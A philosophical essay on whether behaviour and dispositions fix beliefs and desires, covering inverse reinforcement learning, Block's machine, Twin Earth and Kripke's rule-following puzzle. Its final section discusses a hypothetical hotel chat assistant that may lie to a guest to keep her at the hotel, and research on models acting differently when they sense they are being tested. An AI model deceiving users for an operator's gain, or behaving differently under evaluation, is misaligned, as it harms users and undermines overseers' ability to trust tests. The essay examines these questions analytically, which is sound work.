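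One way to change the reward for each step without changing a person's choices is potential shaping, which resembles a loan. Suppose a hotel lends every guest money on arrival and charges interest at a rate that exactly offsets his impatience. The loan gives him no net gain from going there or leaving, so his choices stay the same. The other way is to redistribute reward among the possible results of an action without changing the average. A raffle ticket that wins half the time might be worth 10 to a man if he wins and 0 if he loses, or 6 if he wins and 4 if he loses. The average is 5 in both cases.

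Neither change affects how the person would rank whole policies in the same environment, so Skalse and Abate regard this ambiguity as harmless there. A perfectly rational person reveals less about her preferences than someone who makes mistakes. Except in trivial cases, her policy shows which policies are best for her but not how she ranks the others.

The ambiguity matters when the environment changes. If the chance of winning the raffle falls to one in ten, the ticket is worth 1 on one account of what the man wants and 4.2 on the other. If he could instead spend the money on something worth 3, he would buy the ticket only on the second account. The behaviourist's dispositions include what he would do at these new odds, so although his choices in one environment leave his desires ambiguous, his dispositions may still settle them. Skalse and Abate describe earlier work showing that combining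 evidence from several environments reduces the ambiguity.

Two papers from May 2026 confirm and extend these limits. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the potential-shaping theorem to 2002 work in econometrics. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar theorem for much more general sets of states and actions, and adds that behaviour reveals nothing about rewards in situations the person's policy never leads to. For interactions between several people, *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) does not try to recover exact rewards, but looks for rewards that preserve how the players would respond to each other.

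All these results assume that the observer knows what the person believes about the consequences of her actions. Without this assumption, the noisily rational model has its own version of the account on which Ruth simply wants to do what she does. Set the reward for each action at

$$r(s,a) = \sigma \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

The probabilities of her actions in each state add up to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so every state has the same value. She therefore never has a reason to choose one action over another based on the future, and the model predicts exactly what she does, whatever she believes about the future.

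To infer people's preferences from their choices, economists usually assume "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs about how likely events are match how often those events happen. Rawat and Rust point out that this is a strong assumption. Conversely, if we know what someone wants, we can infer her beliefs from her choices. For example, if a chess player wants to win, we can infer from her moves what she expects her opponent to do.

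Researchers can make useful predictions without resolving these questions. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, a model with 360 million parameters learned travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. But *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of work on travel, warns that when a model leaves something out, the reward it learns can reflect people's beliefs and constraints as well as their preferences. A model built on the assumption that Ruth knew the footbridge was safe would represent her detours as a dislike of footbridges. It would still predict the detours, and its predictions would fail only once an engineer convinced her that the bridge was sound.

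Choices alone also don't reveal how patient someone is. According to *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), we can assume any degree of impatience, and any extra weight on the present, and still find utilities that fit the choices. A man who never goes to the dentist may intensely dislike going, or he may care little about next year's toothache. To tell which, economists look for something that affects his future but that they can assume doesn't affect how much he enjoys the present.

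*Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) shows that economists can in principle recover people's prior beliefs from their decisions, even if those beliefs are false. In its model, people decide how much attention to pay before they choose, and attention has a cost. However, economists must first identify the payoffs, which is hard without knowing the beliefs. The result also assumes that people pay attention in the best way given its cost.

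*Human irrationality* (2021) argues that people's mistakes can reveal more about what they want than perfect rationality would, provided the observer has the right model of the mistakes. Someone who walks home the long way to avoid a bakery, and someone who takes the short way and gives in, both show that cakes tempt them. A person with perfect self-control who walks straight past shows much less. But the paper also finds that wrongly assuming people are rational can lead to worse conclusions than ignoring their behaviour altogether.

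### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

We might hope to learn from behaviour how people choose as well as what they want. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) considers a person who does many tasks with the same planner, meaning the same way of choosing actions given what she wants. Observing several tasks rules out some absurd accounts. If she acts differently in two tasks that differ only in what she is trying to achieve, her planner cannot ignore rewards. But no number of tasks rules out the anti-rational account, on which she wants the opposite of what we think and always acts to get as little of it as possible, because she would then do exactly what we expect.

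So an observer has to bring at least the following assumptions to the behaviour:

- People tend to do what they think will get them what they want, and not what will prevent it.
- Their mistakes are of certain kinds and sizes and not others.
- Their beliefs are roughly what their evidence supports, or else their desires are already known.
- Their desires do not vary with the state of the world, or vary in some known way.
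- If the observer relies on what they say, they mostly say what they believe.

Psychologists discover biases by experiment, but even there behaviour alone does not supply the second assumption, because the experimenters must also assume something about what their subjects want. Tversky and Kahneman found that most students made a mistake about Linda. They could call it a mistake only because they took the students to be trying to give the right answer, or to win the bet. An observer who thought the students wanted to lose would have judged the same choices rational.

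Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and compare the step from behaviour to reward with the step from "is" to "ought". The comparison is a little misleading, because whether Ruth wants to stay dry is a question about Ruth, not about what anyone ought to do. Their argument needs only the weaker point that we cannot get a probability for a reward from behaviour until we say how likely each planner is. They also observe that people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, and infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation. This agreement is good evidence that people share the assumptions, but it is not evidence that the assumptions are true.

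An interpretationist will say that these assumptions do not need to be true in that way. On this view, the woman who longs to be soaked but always keeps herself dry could not exist, because a state that always steered her away from getting wet would not be a desire to get wet. This seems right about the anti-rational account. It also saves the determination claim from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, since the same assumptions apply to everyone with the same policy. It is less convincing about Mira. Valuing money more in the rain and thinking rain likely are both sensible, so the meanings of "desire" and "belief" do not settle which of the two explains her bets.

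## Cases in which dispositions match and content seems to differ

Mira and Jonas would bet the same way on rain but talk about it differently, so their dispositions do not fully match. To refute the determination claim, a critic needs two systems that would behave alike in every circumstance but differ in content. Philosophers are unlikely to find such a pair in real life, so they have used thought experiments.

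### Super-spartans

Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, imagines a community of "super-spartans" who feel pain and dislike it as much as anybody. For ideological reasons, the adults have trained themselves not to wince, scream, sweat or clench their fists. They still report their pain, but in pleasant voices. Since a behaviourist could point out that their children cry, Putnam supposes that after millions of years the children are born speaking the language and sharing the ideology. A behaviourist could also rely on what the super-spartans say, so Putnam adds the "super-super-spartans", who never admit to being in pain and pretend not to know the word. One of them may think "This pain is intolerable", remember that a scream would disgrace her family, and carry on as if nothing were wrong.

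Putnam wanted to show that no statement about behaviour follows from the statement that someone is in pain, not even one containing "normally". He compared pain with polio. Doctors explain the word "polio" by listing symptoms, but they use it for the disease that normally causes those symptoms. They could therefore discover that a patient with every symptom did not have polio. Putnam thought pain is likewise the usual cause of wincing and screaming, and a cause can occur without its usual effects.

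To test the determination claim, we have to add a second person. Suppose Vera is a super-super-spartan with a badly burned hand, and Nils has a similar burn but has never been able to feel pain. Both go on chatting about the weather, but their dispositions may still differ. If somebody talked Vera out of her ideology, she would start to wince and say the burn had hurt all along, whereas Nils would not. (Putnam describes a converted super-spartan who says much the same as Vera.) Since dispositions include what people would do after a change of mind, the critic has to suppose either that nothing could convert Vera or that Nils would perfectly imitate a convert.

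If we grant this, the case depends on the premise that a pain can be present or absent however the person is disposed to behave. The premise is plausible, because hurting seems different from being ready to complain. A behaviourist might answer that the difference between Vera and Nils is meaningless because nobody could test for it. Putnam replied that nobody could test for it by behaviour, but that another kind of test might be possible. Scientists might discover that human brains emit waves which a simple code can turn into coherent English reports of people's unspoken thoughts. If the same code worked on Vera's brain, we could reasonably conclude that she was in pain. This is a good reply, and it also counts against the evidence claim, since the waves would be evidence about Vera's mind without being behaviour.

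Vera also believes that she is in pain, and Nils does not believe that he is. If the case is possible, they differ in belief without differing in their behavioural dispositions. The difference in pain alone would not show anything about content, because pain is not a propositional attitude and it is doubtful that it has content.

This is hard to extend to other beliefs. Suppose the critic says that Vera believes the footbridge is unsafe, although in every possible circumstance she would walk across it, send her children across it and tell people it was sound. When she hid her pain, her hand still hurt. But no particular feeling goes with believing that a bridge is unsafe, so the critic has to say what the belief consists of if she isn't disposed to act on it. Ingrid would say it is a sentence stored in the brain, but this would not persuade Omar.

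The story also explains Vera's silence by her other beliefs and desires, such as her belief that screaming would disgrace her family. This explanation would not be available if she hid all her beliefs and desires at once. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, makes a related point about intelligence, by which he means having thought or reason at all. We can imagine someone who pretends perfectly to be in pain, but it is hard to see how something that could not think could pretend perfectly to think.

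### Block's machine

Ned Block, an American philosopher, therefore designed a case that involves no pretending. Consider typed conversations that last an hour at most. English has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A large team of programmers lists all those in which one party's contributions are sensible, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine then works as follows:

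1. A visitor types a sentence, *A*.
2. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with *A*, picks one at random, and prints its second sentence, *B*.
3. The visitor types *C*. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with *A*, *B*, *C*, picks one, and prints its fourth sentence.
4. It continues in this way until the hour is over.

The machine's replies make sense whatever the visitor types, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it prints a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism.

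Block's conclusion about intelligence has a consequence for content. When Aunt Bertha types "My nephew is late again", she believes something about her nephew, but if the machine has no thoughts, it believes nothing when it prints the same words. Block admits that he has not quite shown that the machine could duplicate a real person, but the programmers could work out Bertha's answers from a theory of her psychology. He also argues that typing is not essential. A creature's eyes might work like film cameras and send its brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. Only finitely many such series fit into an hour, so programmers could in principle list a response to each and use the list to control a robot.

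Block's argument requires the premise that searching a list is not thinking. He does not require intelligent beings to process information as humans do. He would count Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked on quite different principles, as long as the processing was rich enough. He does not say exactly what this richness is, but he needs only one clear case of processing that lacks it.

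The list would be enormous. Block starts from the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about $10^{30}$ grammatical English sentences of twenty words, and assumes, arbitrarily, that $10^{15}$ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are

$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

possible strings. This includes many strings in which the replies are not sensible. We get a smaller figure from another version of the machine, which stores just one reply to each thing the visitor might say at each point. For a conversation in which the visitor makes $n$ remarks, the number of stored replies is

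$$10^{15} + 10^{30} + \dots + 10^{15n} \approx 10^{15n}$$

| Remarks by the visitor | Replies the machine has to store |
|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{15}$ |
| 3 | about $10^{45}$ |
| 6 | about $10^{90}$ |
| 50 | about $10^{750}$ |

The observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. Even if each atom could store a whole reply, there would not be enough atoms to store the replies needed for a conversation in which the visitor spoke six times.

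Block argues that his machine need only be logically possible, because behaviourists offered their view as an account of the concept of intelligence. This is his reply to the natural objection that an impossible machine proves little. He adds that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, in which case the list could fit inside a human head.

Whether this is a good answer depends on what "must" means in the determination claim. If the claim is that no conceivable pair of systems could share all their dispositions and differ in content, the size of the machine is irrelevant. A behaviourist could instead claim only that no such pair could exist under the actual laws of nature. The machine is not a counterexample to this weaker claim, but the claim doesn't help a behaviourist much, because somebody who thought that beliefs were inner processes could accept it too. They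 could add that, under those laws, nothing could behave like Bertha without such processes. A behaviourist needs the stronger claim to say that believing *consists in* having certain dispositions.

Another reply is that the machine and Aunt Bertha have different dispositions, because the machine can converse for only an hour and she can go on for longer. Block points out that the programmers could make the list long enough for a whole human lifetime, and that people do not go on for ever either. One could say that Bertha *would* go on for ever if she had unlimited memory and never grew bored. But to specify what must be unlimited and what must stay the same, one has to distinguish her memory and motives from her ability to use language, and Block thinks a behaviourist is not entitled to these distinctions.

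Daniel Dennett suggested also requiring that an intelligent system produce its replies without an explosive growth in searching. This would exclude the machine, but as Block says, the requirement concerns how the system works inside, so adding it concedes his main point. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues instead that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. This would rescue the determination claim if a longer list could not remove the difference in behaviour.

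Most people will probably agree with Block about the machine if they think about how it works. Its size makes it hard to picture, but each step of the search is easy to understand, and adding entries to the list does not seem to bring it closer to having beliefs.

### Twin Earth and arthritis

Putnam's best-known case concerns two people who, unlike Vera and Nils, feel the same things and, unlike Bertha and the machine, work in the same way. In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), he imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where the clear liquid in the lakes and taps is not H₂O but a different compound, which he called XYZ. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, Oscar lives on Earth and a duplicate of him lives on Twin Earth. (The duplicate can't be quite exact, because human bodies contain a good deal of water, but this doesn't affect the argument.) Both men call the liquid they drink "water".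 Putnam argued that Oscar's word refers to H₂O and his twin's to XYZ, and so "meanings ain't in the head", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him.

The same reasoning applies to belief. When Oscar believes that water puts out fires, his belief is about H₂O, and his twin's corresponding belief is about XYZ. The argument relies on the premise that people use a word like "water" for whatever has the same underlying nature as the stuff around them, even if they do not know what that nature is. One could instead say that in 1750 the word covered any clear, drinkable liquid that filled lakes. Many philosophers find Putnam's account more plausible, because chemists thought they were discovering what water was, not giving the word a new meaning.

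If Putnam is right, whether the twins refute the determination claim depends on how we describe their dispositions.

| Description | Oscar | His twin |
|---|---|---|
| By movements | If thirsty, he would lift a glass and swallow. | The same |
| By objects, with the surroundings changed | If someone handed him a glass of XYZ, he would drink it. | The same |
| By objects, with the surroundings left as they are | If thirsty, he would drink H₂O. | If thirsty, he would drink XYZ. |

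The twins match on the first two descriptions, so if these cover all their dispositions, the determination claim is false. They differ on the last, so if dispositions are described that way, the twins are not a counterexample. The middle row shows that mentioning objects is not enough to distinguish the twins. We also have to leave each man where he is and ask what he would end up drinking.

This can count as a disposition of Oscar's even though it depends partly on his taps, since some ordinary dispositions also depend on things outside their owners. Ruth's key has the power to open her front door, and would lose that power if she changed the lock, even though the key would stay the same. Describing dispositions by their objects doesn't break the behaviourist's rule against mental words either, because "H₂O" is not a mental word. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that the view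 that content depends on surroundings looks behaviouristic, since it plays down what goes on inside people. However, naming the object does not by itself tell us how Oscar thinks of it. He is disposed to drink H₂O, but in 1750 he has no beliefs about hydrogen.

In "Individualism and the Mental" (1979), the American philosopher Tyler Burge argued that content can also depend on how other people use words. He imagined a man who has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it. One day the man's thigh hurts, and he tells his doctor that the arthritis has spread there. She explains that arthritis affects only the joints. He accepts this and asks what else might be wrong with his leg. Burge then supposed that the same man, with the same body and the same history of stimulation, had grown up in a community where doctors also used the word "arthritis" for certain ailments of the thigh.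 He would have made the same remark to his doctor, and it would have been true. Burge concluded that in the first case the man falsely believes he has arthritis in his thigh, but in the second he would have a different belief, because nobody in that community has the concept of arthritis.

Describing the man's dispositions by objects does not help as it did for Oscar, because both communities contain the same ailments and he applies the word to the same ones. The difference appears only if the description includes the people around him. In the actual community, if he told his doctor that he had arthritis in his thigh, she would correct him and he would withdraw the remark. In the imagined one, she would agree and examine his leg. A behaviourist who includes Oscar's taps in the description can include the man's doctor too. But it is hard to say what makes her reply a *correction* without using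 concepts such as meaning and belief, as Føllesdal argued about assent.

Critics of Burge usually reject his premise that the man has the ordinary concept of arthritis even though he misunderstands it. They suggest that he may have a concept of his own that also covers ailments in the thigh, in which case his only mistake is about which word to use. Burge answers that the man accepts he was wrong about his thigh, and doesn't tell the doctor that he meant something else by "arthritis". Burge seems right about how we normally report beliefs.

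Philosophers call content *wide* if it depends on a person's surroundings and *narrow* if duplicates always share it. Someone who describes dispositions by movements can still claim that dispositions determine narrow content. Oscar and his twin both think of the stuff in the taps as clear and drinkable, which explains why they move in the same way when thirsty. Putnam's and Burge's cases do not show that narrow content could differ between two people who would make the same movements.

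### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke set out an argument that he had found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's work, without endorsing it. Suppose Jones has never added a number as large as 57. Somebody asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus:

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

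All her past answers fit both functions. If she meant quus, she should now answer 5 to go on using the word as before.

The suggestion is crazy, as Kripke says, but some fact about Jones ought to make it false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the sceptic lets her remember everything and know every fact about her mind and behaviour that might be relevant. If she said that she was following an instruction, such as "count the two heaps together", the sceptic would ask what made "count" mean counting and not some similar activity that gives 5 for large heaps. The problem applies to thoughts as well as words, because it requires only that some things accord with a content and others do not.

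An obvious answer is that Jones was disposed to reply 125 and not 5. Kripke gave three objections to this:

- **Dispositions are finite.** Some numbers are so long that Jones would die before she had finished reading them, so she has no disposition to add them. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for these numbers.
- **People are disposed to make mistakes.** Smith always forgets to carry, and answers 28 when someone asks him for 19 + 19. If his dispositions determine what he means, he has made no mistake and is correctly calculating some other function.
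- **Dispositions concern what people will say.** If Jones means plus, then 125 is what she *should* say, whether or not she will.

Philosophers disagree about how much this "should" involves, and in particular about whether meaning something by a word creates an obligation to use it in a certain way. Hardly anyone denies the weaker point that an answer can be incorrect given what the speaker means, and even that point poses a problem for a simple dispositional theory.

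Kripke's sceptic concludes that no fact makes it true that anybody means plus. Kripke did not describe two people with the same dispositions who mean different things. If the sceptic is right, the determination claim survives, as it survived Quine's indeterminacy. The case refutes the claim only if we add that Jones definitely means plus and that somebody with exactly her dispositions could have meant quus. Paul Boghossian comes close to adding this when he argues from the finiteness of dispositions that, if there are definite facts about meaning, facts that do not involve meaning cannot settle them.

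### Ideal conditions and normal ones

A dispositionalist can try to answer the first two objections by asking what Jones would say under ideal conditions, with unlimited time, memory and attention and a brain large enough for any sum. Kripke replied that this is circular. With such a brain, she would give the sum if she still meant plus, and the answer quus requires if she meant quus. To make sure that she gave the sum, we would have to specify that she acts on what she meant all along, and what she meant is the fact the sceptic asked for. Berg (2025), in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, makes the charge with no mention of Jones's intentions, arguing that the dispositionalist has assumed a standard of correctness without saying what makes it the standard.

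The English philosopher Simon Blackburn pointed out that ordinary dispositions also cover situations that will never arise. A wine glass would break if someone struck it on a planet of Alpha Centauri, although it would decay before it got there. Boghossian replied that we can imagine the glass there without changing it, whereas Jones would need a brain the size of the universe to add the longest numbers. With a brain like that she could also beat the world chess champion, and nobody thinks she has that ability now.

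*Simple tasks, abstractions, and semantic dispositionalism* (Podlaskowski 2012) examines a more modest proposal, that what Jones means depends on her dispositions to complete simple tasks. Each step of column addition combines two digits and possibly a carried 1, so there are only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases, and Jones can handle all of them. If she repeats these steps, she will get the right sum for numbers of any length. But the sceptic can ask what Jones means by the instruction to repeat them. She may mean "repeat until there are no more columns" or "repeat until there are no more columns or you have done a billion". She will never do a billion, so her dispositions fit both.

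In 2020 the philosopher Jared Warren proposed an account that does not require Jones to have a larger brain. As Berg sets it out, Jones means plus if and only if she is disposed to answer with the sum and this disposition is general and stable over normal situations:

- A situation is **normal** if nothing in it is interfering with her general cognitive functioning. She is not drunk or exhausted, for example, or breathing poisonous fumes.
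- Her disposition is **general** if she gives the sum in the overwhelming majority of situations of the relevant kind.
- It is **stable** if, as the number of independent attempts increases, the ratio of other answers to sums approaches zero.

This account handles occasional slips well. (Taken literally, the last condition is rather demanding. Someone who slipped once in every twenty attempts would fail it, because her ratio of slips to correct answers would stay near 1 to 19 however often she tried.) Smith is a harder case, since he is sober and consistently answers 28. If he would stick to 28 even after counting out two piles of nineteen pebbles, he plausibly does not mean plus. But if he would change his answer, a dispositionalist has to explain why what he says after counting matters more than what he says before.

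This is an instance of a general problem, which Berg takes from Andrea Guardo. Jones may answer differently when she is tired, and a dispositionalist has to explain why her answers when rested determine what she means. It would be circular to say that those answers are the correct ones. Warren appeals instead to the situations in which human cognitive mechanisms evolved and developed. On this view, oxygen affects what people say but does not *interfere* with their thinking, because human minds developed in its presence. Berg has doubts about this reply but does not pursue them.

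Berg has another objection to the condition of stability. Suppose somebody repeatedly asks Jones for 68 + 57, and she always says 125. On another function, the correct answer is 5 at every prime-numbered attempt and 125 at all the others. Her answers don't fit this function at the prime-numbered attempts, but the share of numbers that are prime approaches zero as the numbers get larger. Primes make up 25 of the first 100 numbers but only 78,498 of the first million. So her answers meet Warren's condition of stability for both this function and plus.

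A dispositionalist could reply that Jones's answers fit plus without exception, and that we should choose the function with the fewest exceptions. This reply works only because the example gives Jones a perfect record. Real people make mistakes, and the function with the fewest exceptions would count every mistake as correct, so we need some other reason to prefer plus.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* raises a more general objection. Jones might satisfy all of Warren's conditions while meaning some function other than plus and computing it wrongly every time. Adding that she means plus seems to be the only way to exclude this. The objection is somewhat unfair to Warren, because he is saying what meaning plus *is*, so in his view anyone who satisfies the conditions means plus. It is stronger for numbers that Jones could never add, because her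 dispositions do not favour any answer for them.

Båve (2020) requires only that the relevant statements about what a person would do are true often enough over a period, so it can be vague whether she has a concept. *A Kripkensteinian Dispositionalism* accepts the sceptic's conclusion that no standards of correctness govern our words, and explains meaning by agreement between people's dispositions instead. Guardo (2023), in *A Dilemma for Dispositional Answers to Kripkenstein's Challenge*, objects that philosophers have treated the challenge as if it concerned only new cases. Lane, in *Semantic Dispositionalism and the Rule-Following Paradox*, argues that dispositionalists take for granted what counts as the same sign. They describe how Jones responds to "+", but they also have to say which marks on paper are instances of "+", and this raises the original problem again.

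David Lewis's simpler suggestion, from 1983, is that when several interpretations fit a person's dispositions, the best one gives her words the most natural meanings. Plus is more natural than quus, because adding is a way of going on doing the same thing, whereas quus changes at 57. Boghossian doubts that any single notion of naturalness covers both physical properties, such as electric charge, and mathematical functions. Another objection is that Jones knows what she means without comparing functions for naturalness. This seems less serious, because naturalness could help make it true that she means plus without being something she has to think about.

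Lewis's suggestion is the best defence of the determination claim. Adding is no more natural for Jones than for anybody else, so if dispositions and naturalness together settle what people mean, two people with the same dispositions must mean the same thing, even though dispositions alone would not settle what they mean.

### Dispositions to feel and to infer

Some philosophers have responded to cases like Vera's by widening the range of dispositions. In 2002 Eric Schwitzgebel proposed an account of belief that includes dispositions to have certain experiences and make certain inferences. Owens (2014) defends a version of it, on which having beliefs, desires and character traits is just being disposed to act, think and feel in certain ways. On this view, Ruth's belief that the footbridge is unsafe includes more than her detours and warnings. She would feel alarmed if she saw her children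 on it, and surprised if it held a lorry. If she learned that Omar crossed it every morning, she would conclude that he was taking a risk. She could have these dispositions even if she would never show her feelings or conclusions in her behaviour.

This gives a better account of Vera. If she hides her belief that the footbridge is unsafe, she is hiding what she would feel and conclude. Block's machine would not count as a believer if searching a list is neither feeling nor inferring. The wider dispositions help less with the other cases. Oscar and his twin would feel the same and draw parallel conclusions, unless we describe their thoughts by mentioning H₂O and XYZ. Jones's feelings, like her answers, cover only finitely many sums, and Smith may feel quite sure of 28.

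Calling this view behaviourism would be misleading. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, behaviourists typically dismiss inward experience when explaining the mind, whereas Schwitzgebel makes such experience part of what believing is. His view also implies that the determination claim is false, because two people who would behave alike in every circumstance might differ in what they would feel or infer, and therefore in what they believe.

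The view preserves Ryle's idea that a belief is a broad pattern of tendencies and not a hidden cause of behaviour. Owens rejects the theory that mental states are brain states, and argues that Ryle himself was no behaviourist. Ryle's example of a man who believes that the ice is thin gives some support to this reading of Ryle. The man skates warily and warns other people, but he also dwells in imagination on possible disasters.

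Widening the dispositions makes it harder to answer Brentano's challenge. Ruth would be surprised *that the footbridge held* and would conclude *that Omar was taking a risk*, and both states already have content. An account that includes them may describe her belief correctly, but it does not explain how directedness could arise from movements that lack it.

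## What behavioural tests show about the states of AI systems

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next token (a word or a shorter piece of text) is. To produce an answer, a program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers first train the network to predict existing text, then adjust it to produce answers that people rate highly. People who test these systems often describe the results in mental terms, saying for instance that a model knows some fact, prefers one outcome to another, or has lied. Their evidence is usually text that the model produced.

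Suppose a hotel on an island has a chat assistant built on a language model. The hotel's instructions include the ferry timetable, which lists the last ferry to the mainland at eight, and a request to encourage guests to stay longer. Tessa, a guest, spends an afternoon getting the assistant to play a harbourmaster in a story set in 1950. Then she asks, "When's the last ferry?" The assistant prints "Nine o'clock", and Tessa misses the ferry and has to pay for another night.

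Hanne, an engineer, restarts Tessa's conversation a hundred times from the point just before the question. The assistant prints "Nine o'clock" in forty of these runs. Hanne reports that it lies to guests to keep them at the hotel. Her verdict depends on three inferences:

- **From a finite sample to a disposition.** She infers from a hundred runs how the assistant would treat guests in general.
- **From text to an act.** She takes the printed words to be an assertion, and the assistant's own.
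- **From acts to one assignment of beliefs and desires.** She concludes that the assistant believed the ferry left at eight and wanted Tessa to stay.

### From a hundred runs to a disposition

Hanne has learned that the assistant is disposed to print "Nine o'clock" with a probability of roughly 40 per cent each time she restarts the conversation. She could have found this out without restarting it, because the network computes the probability of each next word. But nobody can look up the probability that Ruth will avoid the footbridge tomorrow. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out the further advantage that a language model starts each new conversation in the same state, with no memory of earlier ones. A person who heard the same question a hundred times would begin to wonder why, and might answer differently as a result.

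But Hanne's report is about guests in general, and she has examined only Tessa's conversation. She cannot try every possible conversation, since there are about as many of them as Block's machine would have to store. Suppose that she rewrites the instructions and then tries 300 conversations with different guests' questions, and finds no false answers about ferries. If the assistant gave a false answer with probability $p$ in each conversation, the probability of this result would be

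$$(1-p)^{300}$$

which is still 5 per cent when $p$ is about 1 per cent. So her result is compatible with nearly one false answer in every hundred conversations. The calculation also assumes that the questions she tried are a fair sample of what guests will ask. Engineers often write test questions themselves, and they may not think of asking about ferries after an afternoon of stories about 1950.

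### Awareness of being tested

A sample can also mislead because the system responds to signs of testing. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI studied this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). In one experimental training run, awareness of being tested rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent.

Saying that a model is aware of a test attributes a belief to it. If a model prints "This looks like a test" while working on a problem, that is evidence of awareness, but it might also print those words because similar ones follow similar texts in its training data. A model that prints no such words may still respond to the signs of a test. Measuring awareness therefore requires inferring mental states from behaviour, as does reaching the verdict that the awareness might undermine.

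Hanne can check whether the assistant answers differently when a conversation looks like a test, without deciding whether it believes anything about tests. She could ask the same question about the ferry in a conversation with "Test User 1" and in one copied from the hotel's records. If the false answers appear only in the copied conversation, she can learn little from her other tests about what happens to guests.

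Awareness of being tested can make a system look worse than it is, as well as better. A model might treat an artificial-looking situation as an invitation to make up a story, and so print a lie in a test that it would never print to a guest.

None of this counts against the determination claim. How a system would behave when nothing suggests it is being tested is one of its dispositions, even though testers have trouble observing it.

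### From printed words to an assertion

"Nine o'clock" was the wrong time, but it doesn't follow that the assistant asserted anything. If a painter puts the wrong time on a harbour board, the board hasn't asserted anything. Føllesdal argued that we need intentional concepts to tell which noises are assent, and the same is true of printed words.

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, asks whether these systems genuinely converse with us or only produce text mechanically. He observes that people have reasons for what they say in conversation. We ask a question because we want to know something and believe that the hearer may know it, and we have reasons for answering too. By this standard, Hanne can treat "Nine o'clock" as an answer only if beliefs and desires explain why the assistant printed it. She therefore has to work out what the assistant did and what it believes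 together, as Liv did with the stranger at the ferry.

Some philosophers doubt that the words have any meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that the outputs could have literal meanings only if the model had certain intentions, which it cannot plausibly have. If they are right, the words that misled Tessa had no literal meaning and so were not false. She was like someone who mistakes scratches on a rock for a signpost.

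This result is surprising, and the words could get a meaning in other ways. The painted board means something because of the people who made it and use it. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* (2026) argues that a model's outputs can have meaning and be true or false, even though its names are not connected to chains of communication among people. Its subtitle refers to the intentions behind the system's design. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) defend the view that even new text can inherit its meaning from the human writing the model was trained on. On either account, "Nine o'clock" could be false even if the assistant is not asserting it.

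Lederman and Mahowald then point out that language models sometimes seem to use new names for new things, which is a problem for the view they have defended. If the assistant made up a name for a footpath that had none, no earlier writer could have connected that name with that path. The problem would be easy to solve if language models had beliefs, desires and intentions of their own. This is some reason to attribute such states to them, but a critic could reply that the name refers to the path only once guests start using it.

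### The model and the characters it plays

Even if "Nine o'clock" was an assertion, the hotel's assistant may not have made it, just as actors can say false things on stage without lying to the audience. Tessa had asked the assistant to play a harbourmaster in 1950, and the time may have been correct for him.

*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) compares a language model to a Dungeons & Dragons player. When a player called Roberta plays a Ruthless Queen, the other players predict what the Queen will do by considering what a ruthless queen would want, although Roberta herself may be kind. The paper argues that users likewise predict and explain the behaviour of a model's characters, including the ordinary helpful assistant, by attributing beliefs and desires to them.

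However, the paper finds nothing corresponding to Roberta behind the character. No single mind is responsible for what the character does, and the network has no unified psychology apart from the default assistant's. We can best predict the network from its physical workings or from what it is designed to do, such as predict the next word. If this is right, Hanne should describe a character, rather than the network, as lying or not lying.

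In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to an abstract model or hardware. On this view, Tessa and the guest next door talked to two different entities, even if the same network produced both sets of answers. This makes a general verdict such as "the assistant lies to guests" harder to justify, because it covers many entities that share a network and a set of instructions.

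The comparison with acting is limited because Tessa really did miss her ferry, while nobody at the table is worse off when the Ruthless Queen lies to her courtiers. Whether the same network will keep giving such answers to other guests matters more to the hotel than which entity made the assertion.

### Four explanations of one false answer

Hanne concluded that the assistant was lying, but at least three other explanations fit what happened to Tessa.

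- **Error:** the assistant had the time wrong, perhaps because its training data contained an older timetable.
- **Deceit:** it had the right time, and printed the wrong one to make Tessa stay.
- **Role-play:** it was still giving the harbourmaster's answers.
- **A misread question:** it took her to be asking when the last ferry arrives at the island, which is nine.

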